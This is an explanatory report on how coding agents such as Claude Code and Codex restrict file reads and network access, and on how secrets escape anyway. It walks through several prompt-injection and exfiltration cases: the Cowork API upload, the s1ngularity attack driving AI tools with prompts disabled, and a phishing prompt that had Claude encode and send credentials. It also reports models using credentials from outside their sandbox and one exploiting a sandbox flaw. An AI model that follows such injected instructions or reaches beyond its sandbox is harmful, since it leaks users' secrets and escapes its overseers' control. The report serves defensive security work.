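At launch, Claude Code could read files without asking but needed the user's approval for writes, shell commands and network access. Its users were mostly developers, who could judge what a command would do. Within weeks, however, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts pay less attention to each one. Users approved about 93% of the prompts. Anthropic then added the operating-system sandbox, which still allowed reads but let most commands run without a prompt as long as they stayed inside the boundary. The number of prompts fell by 84%.

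Neither figure directly measures safety. Most of the requests were probably reasonable, so a 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped checking them. The 84% figure measures how many interruptions the sandbox avoided, not how many attacks it stopped. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. Some of them may have replaced step-by-step approval with more general supervision.

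Still, the figures help explain why a vendor would hesitate to restrict reading. When a sandbox blocks a file that a tool needs, the user gets an error, a prompt or a request to run the command without the sandbox. If this happens too often, the user may turn the sandbox off. Zed makes this point about its own defaults: "A disabled sandbox is not a very effective sandbox." *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which collects user reports about agents and files, includes a complaint that Codex's sandbox blocked the graphics processor, forcing people to disable all its protections to run machine-learning work.

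For *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people before building a sandbox based on a small virtual machine. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) currently used a sandbox, 7 had used one but stopped, and 35 never had. The 33 current and former users complained most often about networking and about having to set up their tools and logins again, with eight mentions each. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. But nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

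Prasakis describes the survey as informal and warns against generalising from it. The respondents came from a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online groups, and a third of them worked in security. Some respondents may have used a sandbox without knowing it, because 26 used Codex, which turns its sandbox on by default.

Among people without a sandbox, 60% had never considered using one, while 25.7% thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. For this group at least, lack of interest was a bigger obstacle than inconvenience. Default settings are therefore very important, which supports both sides of the argument. A sandbox that is on by default has to work with ordinary tools, or people will switch it off. But people who never think about sandboxes won't add read rules, so whatever the default leaves readable will stay readable to their agents.

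### The case for restricting reads

Some users have asked for stricter limits. In November 2025, thomas34298 complained in *Codex can read sensitive files outside the CWD without approval* that Codex could read files outside the current working directory (CWD) without asking. The model usually refused a direct request to read the SSH key, but the sandbox didn't prevent it, so a prompt injection might succeed. OpenAI's security documentation at the time said that Codex could automatically read files, make edits and run commands in the working directory but needed approval to work outside it, so a new user could easily conclude that the rest of the disk was off limits.

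According to the same user, Codex's maintainers closed issues about the problem and suggested running Codex in a Docker container or a virtual machine. Other people had similar complaints. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a report that Codex read a `.env` file without permission while exploring a project to fix a test, the same kind of task as the one on the developer's laptop.

These users have a strong case. If a read limit is too strict, a command fails and the user can make an exception, but if it is too loose, a secret may leak unnoticed and the developer can't get it back. The people most at risk are the least likely to set up a virtual machine, because they don't know that the agent can read their keys. Vendors can also keep a list of where common tools store credentials more easily than each user can. Koda already has such a list but uses it only to block writes.

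The developers' answer also has advantages. A list of hidden files is never complete, and an incomplete one may give users false confidence. If the user puts only the project in a container, the SSH key is not there, and nobody has to remember to hide it. A container also encloses the whole agent, while a sandbox for shell commands may leave the harness's own file-reading tool outside. Hiding a file from every command the agent starts can also break work the user wants done, as Roy's compiler shows.

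However, this is a lot to expect of users as general advice. Wiesen considered basing Codex's own protection on Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, but rejected it. Codex needs to work on the user's actual files with the user's own tools, and connecting those to a separate desktop would take extra setup. Windows Sandbox also isn't available on the Home edition of Windows. So OpenAI decided that this kind of virtual machine was unsuitable for its product, while Codex's developers recommended a container or virtual machine to users who wanted to protect their keys. By June 2026, OpenAI had documented a way to block reads of chosen files without blocking writes to the project, so users could get at least part of what they wanted within Codex.

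### What the technology requires and what vendors chose

In Codex on Windows, the difference between how reading and writing are treated reflects both product choices and the tools Windows provides. The prototype used a "write-restricted token", which makes Windows run an additional permission check when a process tries to write. Windows also has integrity levels, which work much like Biba's rule for writing and stop a less trusted process from changing a more trusted file. Wiesen rejected them because marking the project as less trusted would have let any low-integrity program on the machine write to it.

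The final design, however, made it easy to restrict reading. To let the firewall identify Codex's commands, OpenAI ran them under separate Windows accounts. By default, one Windows user can't read another's profile folder, which holds most of their files, so the new accounts couldn't read much of the developer's data. OpenAI wanted the sandbox to read everything the real user could, so it added a setup step that gave the new accounts access to the profile folder. This step can be slow, so it runs in the background.

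OpenAI chose the more convenient option of opening the whole profile to reading, because many simple file reads would otherwise have failed. It could have granted access to the developer's tools and kept the rest of the profile closed, much as *Aegis OS* does on Linux, but that would have taken more work and probably broken some tools.

The same distinction applies to other products. A sandbox has to let commands read system libraries and has to protect its own settings from change. A path rule also can't let a compiler read a file while stopping the agent from reading it through another command. None of this requires giving a test run access to AWS credentials or browser cookies. As of October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code has a single setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading most of the home directory while keeping the project readable, but users have to turn it on.

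## How a readable secret leaves the machine

If a sandbox lets commands read the SSH key, only its network limit keeps the key on the laptop. The network limit would have to cover every route information can leave by to replace a read limit, including the routes the developer needs for ordinary work. Most sandboxes check only which hosts a shell command contacts. Secrets can also leave in text sent to the model provider, in uploads to approved websites, through tools outside the sandbox and in published code.

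### The confinement problem

The difficulty is much older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. The customer can't hide the data from the service, which needs it to work. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing the data to anyone except the customer.

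On the laptop, the developer is the customer, and the service is the agent and every program it starts. Lampson listed several ways a service could leak data, and most have a rough counterpart in a coding agent.

| How Lampson's service leaks data | How a coding agent could do the same |
|---|---|
| Remembers the data until its owner next uses the service | Saves a secret in its notes, which a later session loads |
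| Writes the data to a file that its owner can read | Commits a secret to a public repository |
| Sends a message to a program that its owner controls | Uploads a secret to an attacker's account on an approved host |
| Hides the data in the bill for its work | Includes a secret in the text that goes to the model provider |
| Varies its load on the computer in a pattern that another program can observe | Varies the timing of permitted requests |

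Lampson called a service's bill a legitimate channel, because the service has to produce it, and the pattern of load it puts on the system a covert channel, because nobody meant that to carry information. An SSH private key is usually no more than a few thousand characters long, so even a slow covert channel could carry it. But an attacker hardly needs a covert channel while the agent can push to GitHub, so legitimate channels matter most on a personal machine.

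A program that can't call other programs is fairly easy to confine, but it can't run a test suite or push a branch. For programs that do call others, Lampson proposed that the customer must trust or confine each program called, and must be able to control what goes into the legitimate channels. Coding agents often meet neither condition.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Lampson worried about a service whose owner wanted the data, but with an AI agent, an attacker may only need to write something the agent reads. Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), names three things that together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, which tell the agent what to read and where to send it. If any of the three is missing, this kind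 of attack fails.

The laptop has all three as soon as the developer approves GitHub. The agent can read the SSH key and the AWS file, it reads bug reports and other people's code, and its commands can upload to GitHub for the rest of the session. An agent that read no untrusted content would be of little use for programming, and a sandbox with open reading does not restrict access to private data, so its only defence against theft is the limit on sending.

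Willison recommends avoiding the combination rather than relying on filters to catch malicious text. Vendors may advertise that a filter stops 95% of attacks, but he considers that a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewording the text until one version gets through.

The trifecta tests for theft by prompt injection, so an agent that passes can still leak secrets in other ways. It can disclose a password by accident without reading anything hostile. A user can also unknowingly supply the attacker's text, and then nothing in the session looks untrusted.

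### The text that goes to the model provider

When an agent uses a hosted model, the harness sends whatever a sandboxed command prints to the provider as part of the context, regardless of the sandbox's network rules. Putting the whole harness inside a sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the sandbox then has to allow connections to the provider. Filtering by hostname can limit which providers receive the text, but it can't remove a password from it.

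A program can read a secret without adding it to the model's context. The compiler in Roy's example turns the confidential files into compiled code that stays on the machine. The test on the laptop can likewise read the database password and log in without printing it, so the password never reaches the model.

That depends on what the test prints, though. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveys security research on building software by describing it to an AI system. In the typical design the paper describes, the context includes source files, configuration and compiler messages, and the system feeds error messages, failing tests and logs back to the model so that it can try again. If the laptop's test fails because the database rejects the connection, the error message may include the full connection string with its password.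 The agent would then have disclosed the password without opening the `.env` file.

Jha and colleagues draw separate trust boundaries between the agent and its tools, between the agent and the model, and between the local machine and the cloud. A shell sandbox works at the first boundary, but the context crosses the other two. The harness assembles that context from whatever the tools return, so the developer has little of the control over its contents that Lampson's customer needed.

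Disclosing a secret to the provider is usually less dangerous than having it stolen, but the provider may keep a copy for some time, and the developer can't check who has access to it.

Once a secret is in the context, the model can repeat it in a file, a commit message or a web request without reading the original again. Anthropic notes that a growing share of agents' context persists between sessions, in memory features, instruction files and the saved state of long-running agents. Its concern is prompt injection, which could survive there and load again each time the agent starts, but a password the agent wrote into its notes would survive in the same way.

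*I leaked secrets* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an accidental leak of this general kind. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it collected all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. The assistant reported that it had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions and exposed production passwords. A model's account of its past sessions can be wrong, so the number of sessions is weaker evidence than the leak itself. Missing files are a common problem, and programmers commonly investigate them by printing every variable. On the laptop, the same step would put `GITHUB_TOKEN` into the context.

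### Approved domains that accept uploads

A network allow list can include places that are unsafe to contact, as a case involving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, shows. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders its user chooses and the network addresses on an allow list. The list had to include the address of Anthropic's API, through which programs use its models, because Cowork can't work without it.

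An outside party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use this address to steal files. The attack began with a malicious file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them through the API's file storage service. The proxy let the request through because the destination was on the allow list, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

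The virtual machine and the allow list both worked as designed. Anthropic had thought of the allow list as a filter on destinations, but concluded that each entry is better understood as granting capabilities. Approving a domain gives the agent, and therefore anyone who can steer it, access to every function at that domain. In this case, allowing the agent to use the model also allowed it to upload files to any Anthropic account.

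Anthropic fixed the problem with a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which intercepts and reads requests to the API. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program.

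This fix is hard to apply to other sites. Anthropic knew which token a legitimate Cowork request should carry and controlled both the product and the API. GitHub accepts pushes, comments, new repositories and file uploads from millions of accounts. A developer who approves `github.com` so that the agent can push one branch has also approved all of these, including uploads to an attacker's account. Anthropic gives `github.com` as an example of a broad domain that can be used to send data out.

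Approvals can also allow more than the developer expects. If the developer chooses not to be asked again about a host, Claude Code saves a rule that keeps it open in later sessions. That rule has the same form as a permission for the web-fetching tool, and either approval grants both kinds of access. Letting the tool read pages from a site therefore also lets sandboxed commands connect to that site. A developer who only wanted the agent to read documentation may have given it somewhere to upload files. An entry without a port number opens every port on the host.

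Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname that the command supplies, so Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach a host outside the allow list by disguising the request. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports a similar problem in Vercel Sandbox, a product built mainly for isolation. The security startup AIR found a network filtering flaw that could let an agent send data past the allow list, but it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

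### Tools outside the sandbox

Lampson's rule about calling other programs applies to the parts of an agent that run outside its sandbox, such as Claude Code's web-fetching tool and local MCP servers. A sandboxed command may be unable to contact a host that another tool in the same session can reach.

The agent can also combine tools. Suppose the file-reading tool opens the AWS file and its contents enter the context. The model then calls another tool to fetch a web page, post a comment or send an email. Any of these requests can carry text out, including the web page request, because an address can contain data. No shell command has run, so the sandbox has had nothing to check. Whether the secret gets out depends on each tool's permission rules and on whether the developer notices.

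Some of these tools run on remote servers. Anthropic points out that a remote tool can change its behaviour after the user approves it, whereas a user can inspect a locally installed tool and pin its version. Even a trustworthy tool can carry hostile data. A GitHub connector, for example, can pass a malware check and still bring an attacker's instructions into the agent's context from a project's description file. A connector to GitHub or an email account can both bring in untrusted content and send data out, which are two parts of Willison's trifecta.

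The developer may also have exempted some commands from the sandbox to make them work, such as Git's network commands on macOS. Anthropic notes that these commands can then reach any host, including hosts that aren't on the allow list. Exempting Git to fix a failed push therefore also lets it send files to those hosts.

### Published code and logs

The output the developer asked for can contain a secret too. An agent might copy the database password from the `.env` file into a test to make it pass, or include the `.env` file itself in a commit. The push goes to the right repository with the developer's approval. If the repository is public, anyone can copy the password. Deleting it in a later commit doesn't remove it from the project's history. Many projects also run their tests on a server after each push and keep the logs, so a test that prints its settings can publish a password in those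 logs.

A person who reviews the changes may catch this, but agents increasingly finish the work before that review. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy for coding systems. At the fourth level (counting from zero), the human reviews only the finished result, such as a pull request, instead of approving each step. By then, the agent has pushed the code to a shared server. A review can still keep the password out of the main version of the project, but it may come too late to keep it private.

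In a compromise of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, attackers deliberately published the secrets they stole and used AI tools to help steal them. On 26 August 2025, they used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to the Nx maintainers' security advisory, the packages ran a script during installation that searched the computer for credentials and posted them to a repository under the victim's GitHub account. The repositories were public, and the attack became known as "s1ngularity" because their names included that word.

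The script also looked for installed AI command-line tools, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. If it found one, it started the tool with its permission prompts turned off and asked it, in plain English, to search the disk for wallets, keys and other sensitive files. The attackers used the tool as a search program, so they didn't have to trick an agent that was already working on something else.

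Researchers at the security company Wiz found more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens in the leaked data. Attackers later used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public, which leaked their code too. The original script also changed shell startup files so that opening a new terminal would try to shut the computer down. The package therefore violated both confidentiality and integrity, although victims could repair the startup files much more easily than they could recover the secrets.

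The stolen data went to GitHub, a site many developers need to allow. The upload used the victim's own account, so a check like the one Anthropic added to Cowork, which looks for somebody else's key, would have accepted it. The repositories were public, so the attackers could collect the data.

An agent's sandbox couldn't have protected a developer who installed the package in an ordinary terminal, because the script then ran outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. If an agent had installed the package inside its sandbox, the script could still have searched the disk and published what it found if it could read any file, `GITHUB_TOKEN` was in the environment and access to GitHub was already approved. The write limits would have protected the shell startup files in the home directory. Hiding the SSH and AWS folders would have left the script much less to publish, but the GitHub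 token would still have been exposed unless the sandbox had also removed it from the environment.

### Why the model may not notice

One response to all these exits is to train the model to refuse suspicious requests and to add classifiers, smaller models that look for attacks. Jha and colleagues found that most defences in the research they reviewed rely on a model's judgement. These defences have improved. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt to the model's responses, they succeeded about 5–6% of the time.

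In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, the attack avoided these defences by going through the user, and Claude sent out the AWS credentials file in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher phished the employee with an email that looked like a colleague's ordinary request to run something and included a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. The prompt told Claude to encode the file's contents before sending them.

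All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the 24 successes don't give a general success rate for phishing, but they do show that the attack didn't succeed by luck. Defences against prompt injection check for a conflict between what the user wants and instructions in other text. Here the user had typed the instruction, so there was no conflict to find. Sending a file to a server is also a normal part of a developer's work. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

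A prompt asking the employee to approve the outside server might not have helped, because someone who trusted the email enough to paste its text could easily have approved the connection as one more setup step. Anthropic afterwards recommended egress controls and hiding the AWS folder. Egress controls fail if the attacker finds a server that the user has already approved, but hiding the folder works whatever the destination.

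Staff later shared the prompt on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the text could now reach an agent without further phishing. The team added a marker string to the conversation so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

Resisting injected text and refusing a malicious user are also separate abilities, and one can improve without the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it covers. But when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. It also helped with legitimate security work more often than the others, so some of the difference may come from a greater willingness to help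 in general.

Models can also look for credentials when no attacker is involved, though the newest results are much better. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic ran in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

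The scenarios were designed to give the model an opportunity, so 3.1% doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The behaviour has also occurred outside Anthropic's own tests. An external partner saw the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

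For the laptop, the more important limitation is that the test counts only how often a model crosses a boundary, and most sandboxes let the model read the AWS file by default. A model could get a perfect score and still open the file while investigating a failed test, because the sandbox's rules don't forbid it.

### How far a stricter network limit helps

Users can make the network limit much tighter than the defaults. In Claude Code, a strict allow list blocks any host that isn't on it, without prompting the user. If the outside server in the phishing exercise wasn't on the list, the list would have stopped a sandboxed command from contacting it, even if the employee was willing to approve the connection.

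Shorter approvals help with a different problem, which is that a host opened for one command can stay open for later ones. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, and a command can list the hosts it needs. If the classifier approves the list, those hosts open for that command alone and close when it finishes. The push could then reach GitHub without leaving it open to the next test run. But the push could still carry a secret, and the classifier can make mistakes. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for.

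A proxy that decrypts traffic can inspect the content as well as the destination. Anthropic recommends a custom proxy of this kind for users who need stronger guarantees. Such a proxy could block a request containing a string that looks like an AWS key. It would have more trouble recognizing a disguised secret, and the prompt in the phishing exercise told Claude to encode the file before sending it. Content inspection therefore works better against accidents, such as an agent sending a password in plain text, than against an attacker who expects inspection.

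Blocking the network completely is stronger than any of these. For a task that needs no outside services, such as fixing a local test, a sandbox with no network access and no outside tools would stop a command from sending the SSH key to a stranger, even if the command could read any file. Anything the command prints would still go to the model provider, and anything it writes into the project could still leave the machine when the developer pushes the code.

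So a network limit can replace a read limit only when the task needs no connections, the provider is an acceptable recipient for anything on the disk, and somebody checks the results before publishing them. The developer's task fails the first condition because it ends with a push. A rule that hides the AWS file protects it against all these exits, provided the rule covers every tool that can read files and the agent can't reach another copy. Such a rule can't protect the database password, which the test has to read, or the credential that Git needs. Those secrets need some other protection, such as a proxy that supplies the real value outside the sandbox.

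## Hiding files from the agent with read rules

A read rule sets which paths an agent's commands or tools may open. Whether the rule hides a file as intended depends on how the product resolves overlapping rules and which of the agent's tools it covers.

### Deny lists, allow lists and overlapping rules

A deny list hides the files it names and leaves everything else readable, while an allow list does the reverse. The two differ most in what happens when the developer forgets a path. Suppose the developer's deny list covers the SSH and AWS folders but not the folder where a package manager keeps its publishing token. Commands can still read the token, and no error reveals the gap. If an allow list leaves out the folder that holds the Python packages, the test fails at once and the developer adds the folder.

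Real configurations usually mix the two. A developer might hide the home directory, allow reads of the project inside it, and then hide one file in that project. Each project file then matches more than one rule, and products differ in how they choose which one applies.

| Rules | Which rule applies | Result of denying the home directory and allowing the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox (Anthropic, October 2026) | The rule with the narrower path | Commands can read the project |
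| Codex's permission profiles (OpenAI, July 2026) | The more specific rule. For the same path, deny beats write and write beats read | Commands can read the project |
| Claude Code's permission rules (Anthropic, November 2026) | Any deny rule, then any ask rule, then any allow rule, however specific | The file tools can't read the project |

In Claude Code's permission rules, a deny pattern that starts with an exclamation mark exempts files from an earlier deny pattern in the same settings file. A developer can use this to block every file ending in `.env` except `sample.env`, but not to unblock a file inside a folder that another rule blocks as a whole.

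Published advice conflicts on which sandbox read rule takes priority. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, updated in August 2026, states that `allowRead` overrides `denyRead`, whereas Anthropic's October documentation gives priority to the rule with the narrower path. If the developer denies the home directory and allows the project inside it, the project is readable under both versions. But if the developer allows the project and denies its `.env` file, the file is readable under Vermont's version and hidden under Anthropic's. Anthropic's page is newer and comes from the vendor, but a developer who depends on this behavior should test it with a file that contains no real secret.

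### A Claude Code configuration for the laptop

Suppose the developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and keeps the project in a folder under the home directory. In the project's settings file, the developer adds the home directory to `denyRead` and the project folder, written as a single dot, to `allowRead`. The SSH key, the AWS file and the browser's files match only the deny rule, so sandboxed commands can't open them. The source files match both rules, but commands can still read them because the allow rule has the narrower path and takes precedence.

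The dot is easy to get wrong. In the project's settings it means the project folder, but in the developer's personal settings it means Claude Code's own configuration folder, so the project stays hidden. The error message can also be misleading: a hidden file appears not to exist on Linux, while macOS reports that the operation is not permitted, according to Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide for software projects that use Claude Code.

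The test may need files outside the project. makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* describes one software team's working setup, which hides the home directory and then allows access again to the settings and caches of the team's language version managers and browser-testing tool, Claude Code's own configuration, and any other projects the agent needs. The team also lets Git commands run outside the sandbox, where the read rules don't apply, so that the agent can rebase and merge.

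Claude Code has a separate `sandbox.credentials` setting for secrets. An entry in deny mode either hides a file, as `denyRead` does, or removes an environment variable before each sandboxed command runs. According to the programming blog Arrange Act Assert, the setting was added in version 2.1.187. The blog recommends it as the minimum to start with. An entry for the SSH folder is redundant while the whole home directory is hidden. If the developer later made the home directory readable again, the entry would keep the key hidden, because the narrower path takes precedence.

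Claude Code combines the credential deny entries from all the settings files it loads, and no file can cancel another's entries. It also combines `allowRead` lists, but an extra entry in those widens access. A company's administrator can make Claude Code ignore every `allowRead` entry except the company's own.

None of these sandbox settings affects Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool. The University of Vermont says the most common mistake is believing that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. To stop the tool from opening the SSH key, the developer needs a permission rule that denies reading it. The rule also applies when the developer mentions the key in a prompt, when a connected editor shares it as the open file, and when Claude Code recognises that a shell command reads it by name. On its own, the rule doesn't cover a search that reaches the key without naming it, or a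 script that opens the key itself. With the sandbox on, Claude Code adds these permission rules to the sandbox's list, so one rule can cover both the tool and shell commands, while a `denyRead` entry covers only the commands.

Several details can leave a permission rule weaker than it looks:

- Sandbox settings and permission rules write paths differently. A single leading slash means the root of the disk in the sandbox settings, but in a permission rule it means a folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule. A developer who copies a path from one list to the other may hide the wrong folder.
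- A `.claudeignore` file has no effect, although its name suggests otherwise.
- A mod, which is a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code, can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. By default this can't happen if the computer has company-managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login.

A file can also have more than one name. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) lists a June 2026 fix for deny rules on the home directory, which had failed when a path referred to that directory in another way. For symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, Anthropic now applies a deny rule if either the link or its target matches, but an allow rule only if both do. Joshi points out a harder case for sandboxes. If someone made a hard link, which is a second name for the same stored data, before the sandbox started, a rule that hides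 the first name leaves the second one readable.

A developer who wants to hide everything outside the project can avoid much of this work with the setting `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`. It limits what sandboxed commands can read and stops the file-reading tools from opening paths outside the working directories, even in the mode that skips permission prompts. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic added a matching setting for the tools that write files. Neither setting hides the `.env` file, because it is inside the project.

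### A Codex configuration for the laptop

According to *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex added deny-read patterns in version 0.125, in April 2026. OpenAI's July documentation describes the settings needed to build a strict profile for the laptop.

| Rule in the profile | Effect on the laptop |
|---|---|
| Extend the built-in `:workspace` profile | Commands can change the project, but not Codex's settings or Git's data |
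| Deny `:root` | Hides the whole disk, unless a more specific rule reopens part of it |
| Allow reading of `:minimal` | Reopens the system paths that common tools need |
| Deny `**/*.env` in the workspace | Hides files in the project whose names end in `.env` |

The SSH key, the AWS file and the browser data match only the rule on the root, so commands can't read them. A source file matches both the root rule and the more specific workspace rule, so commands can read and change it. The `.env` file matches those two rules and the even more specific pattern, which hides it. Any Python packages in the developer's home directory also stay hidden unless the developer adds a rule for them.

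The pattern would miss a file such as `.env.local`, whose name doesn't end in `.env`. Anthropic's example settings for Claude Code therefore use two patterns, one for `.env` itself and one for names that continue after it. They also deny reads of a folder called `secrets`.

On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to turn the pattern into a list of matching files before the sandbox starts. Searching a large project to any depth could take a long time, so the `glob_scan_max_depth` setting limits how many levels Codex scans. OpenAI's example uses three. The list wouldn't include a `.env` file deeper than the limit or one that a command creates after the scan, so the rule may not hide either of them. OpenAI also suggests writing a separate pattern for each level, which makes the limit visible in the configuration.

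Outside company-managed setups, if any configuration file that Codex loads contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex ignores the whole profile and uses its older sandbox settings instead. That line could leave a developer's SSH key readable even if every read rule in the profile is correct.

Here is how well the laptop's secrets are protected if the developer uses either Claude Code, with outside reads blocked and a credential entry for `GITHUB_TOKEN`, or Codex, with the profile above.

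| Secret | Can a sandboxed command read it in Claude Code? | Can a sandboxed command read it in Codex? |
|---|---|---|
| SSH private key | No | No |
| AWS credentials file | No | No |
| Browser cookies and saved passwords | No | No |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | No | File rules don't affect it |
| Database password in `.env` | Yes | No, so the test can't read it either |

### Removing secrets from environment variables

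A file rule can't hide an environment variable, because a process can read the variable without opening a file. The launcher or the harness has to remove the variable before the process starts. How much protection this gives depends on where in the chain of processes it happens.

Claude Code's credential entries remove the named variables only from sandboxed commands, so hooks and local MCP servers, which run outside the sandbox, keep them. Claude Code's `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` setting strips credentials from every process Claude Code starts, with or without the sandbox. Apache Magpie uses a small wrapper to start Claude Code without variables that look like credentials, so the harness itself doesn't have them to pass on.

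Someone also has to decide which variables are secret. A list of specific names misses any token the developer forgot. Joshi instead proposes removing every variable with a secret-looking name, along with the agent's own credential, and requiring explicit approval for a tool that needs one of them. But names can mislead too: `DATABASE_URL` sounds like an address but often contains a full connection string with a password. To catch gaps in the name patterns, Joshi suggests setting a harmless marker variable for each pattern and checking that no command can see it.

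Removing secrets from the environment matters more once the developer has hidden files. In the accidental leak that Udinmwen reported, an assistant that couldn't find its configuration file collected every variable on the computer. On Linux, a read rule produces the same kind of "missing file" error. If the developer has removed `GITHUB_TOKEN`, a search like that won't find it.

Removing the token also breaks the tools that need it. The laptop's agent can no longer push over HTTPS with `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and if the SSH folder is hidden, a push over SSH may fail too. The developer can push from an ordinary terminal after reviewing the work, or use a masked credential, which lets a command make authenticated requests without having access to the real token.

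Apache Magpie keeps GitHub's command-line tool working by running it outside the sandbox, where it can read its own login file. A tool that can read a login may also be able to print it, so the guide's conclusion that neither the agent nor a sandboxed command can ever read that file is too strong. Magpie reduces this risk by requiring prompts before many of the tool's actions, but the guide says an attacker who can reword a command can easily get around such prompts.

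### Secrets known by place and secrets known by name

Joshi divides secrets on a disk into those identified by location and those identified by name. SSH keys, cloud logins and package-publishing tokens are identified by location, because the tools that use them keep them in fixed folders. Files such as `.env`, or those with "key" in their names, are identified by name and can be anywhere.

A vendor can hide secrets by location with a short list of folders, which rarely interferes with a project. The laptop's test doesn't need the AWS folder, so hiding it doesn't affect the developer until a task involves Amazon's cloud. Joshi recommends hiding these folders in every mode, from every command and every file tool, and never reopening them. This is hard to do, and Joshi's own harness failed to meet the requirement. Search, upload and file-serving tools can run inside the harness, where a sandbox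 around its child processes doesn't restrict them.

Hiding secret files by name is difficult because they are also ordinary project files. For example, the project's code may read the `.env` file to determine which database to use. If a rule hides that file, a test that needs the database fails for a reason unrelated to the bug the agent is trying to fix. The agent may then waste time on the wrong problem or ask to run the test outside the sandbox, where the developer's full access applies.

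A name pattern may also hide a sample file full of dummy values but miss a backup of the real file with "copy" or `.bak` added to its name. It can't detect a password inside a file called `settings.yml`. Joshi suggests testing the rules against at least 50 variations of the names, then running ordinary work, including tests that use the project's environment file, to see what the rules have broken.

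Apache Magpie lists secrets inside the project as a remaining risk, because the agent's file-reading tool will put a secret into the context if it opens the file containing it. The guide recommends keeping secrets out of the project. On the laptop, the developer could move the database password to a file outside the project, but the test would then need permission to read that file, which brings back the same problem.

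### Fifteen ways to read one file

Roy examined this problem in one real deployment, where Claude Code ran in a container and worked on the flow solver with the confidential models. He listed fifteen ways the contents of a protected file could reach the model's context, and asked whether the container, the permission rules, the sandbox or the written instructions to the agent would stop each one.

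The container stopped none of them, because the confidential files had to be inside it for the build. The instructions could state the rule but couldn't enforce it. The other two mechanisms covered different routes.

| What would refuse the read | Routes | What the routes involve |
|---|---|---|
| Both the sandbox and the permission rules | 2 | Commands that name a listed program and the file |
| The sandbox only | 7 | Commands whose text doesn't match the permission rules |
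| The permission rules only | 1 | Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool |
| Neither | 5 | The compiler, a build script, the project's version history, a hook and an MCP server |

The study is mostly an analysis of rules and documentation. Roy classified 15 routes under each of four mechanisms, for 60 classifications in all. He took four directly from his rules and five from Anthropic's description of what each mechanism covers. He reached 21 by reasoning, and the other 30 follow from the container and the instructions blocking nothing. He had seen only two routes refused, both in a test with decoy files, and didn't try the other 13. No second person checked the classifications. The counts show where this deployment had no applicable rule, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed. Each route also stands for a class of similar ones.

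Roy describes the five uncovered routes as a failure of complete mediation, the principle in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper that a system must check every access to every object. Two mechanisms can share the checks if every read goes through at least one of them, but some reads here went through neither.

The result is less discouraging for the laptop's SSH key than for its `.env` file. In Roy's sandbox, the compiler and the build script could still read the protected files because the build needed them, and the version history held other copies. No build needs the SSH key, and it shouldn't be in the project's history, so a sandbox rule could block all three of those routes. Hooks and MCP servers could still reach the key because they run outside the sandbox. The `.env` file has the same problem as Roy's model files because the test must read it.

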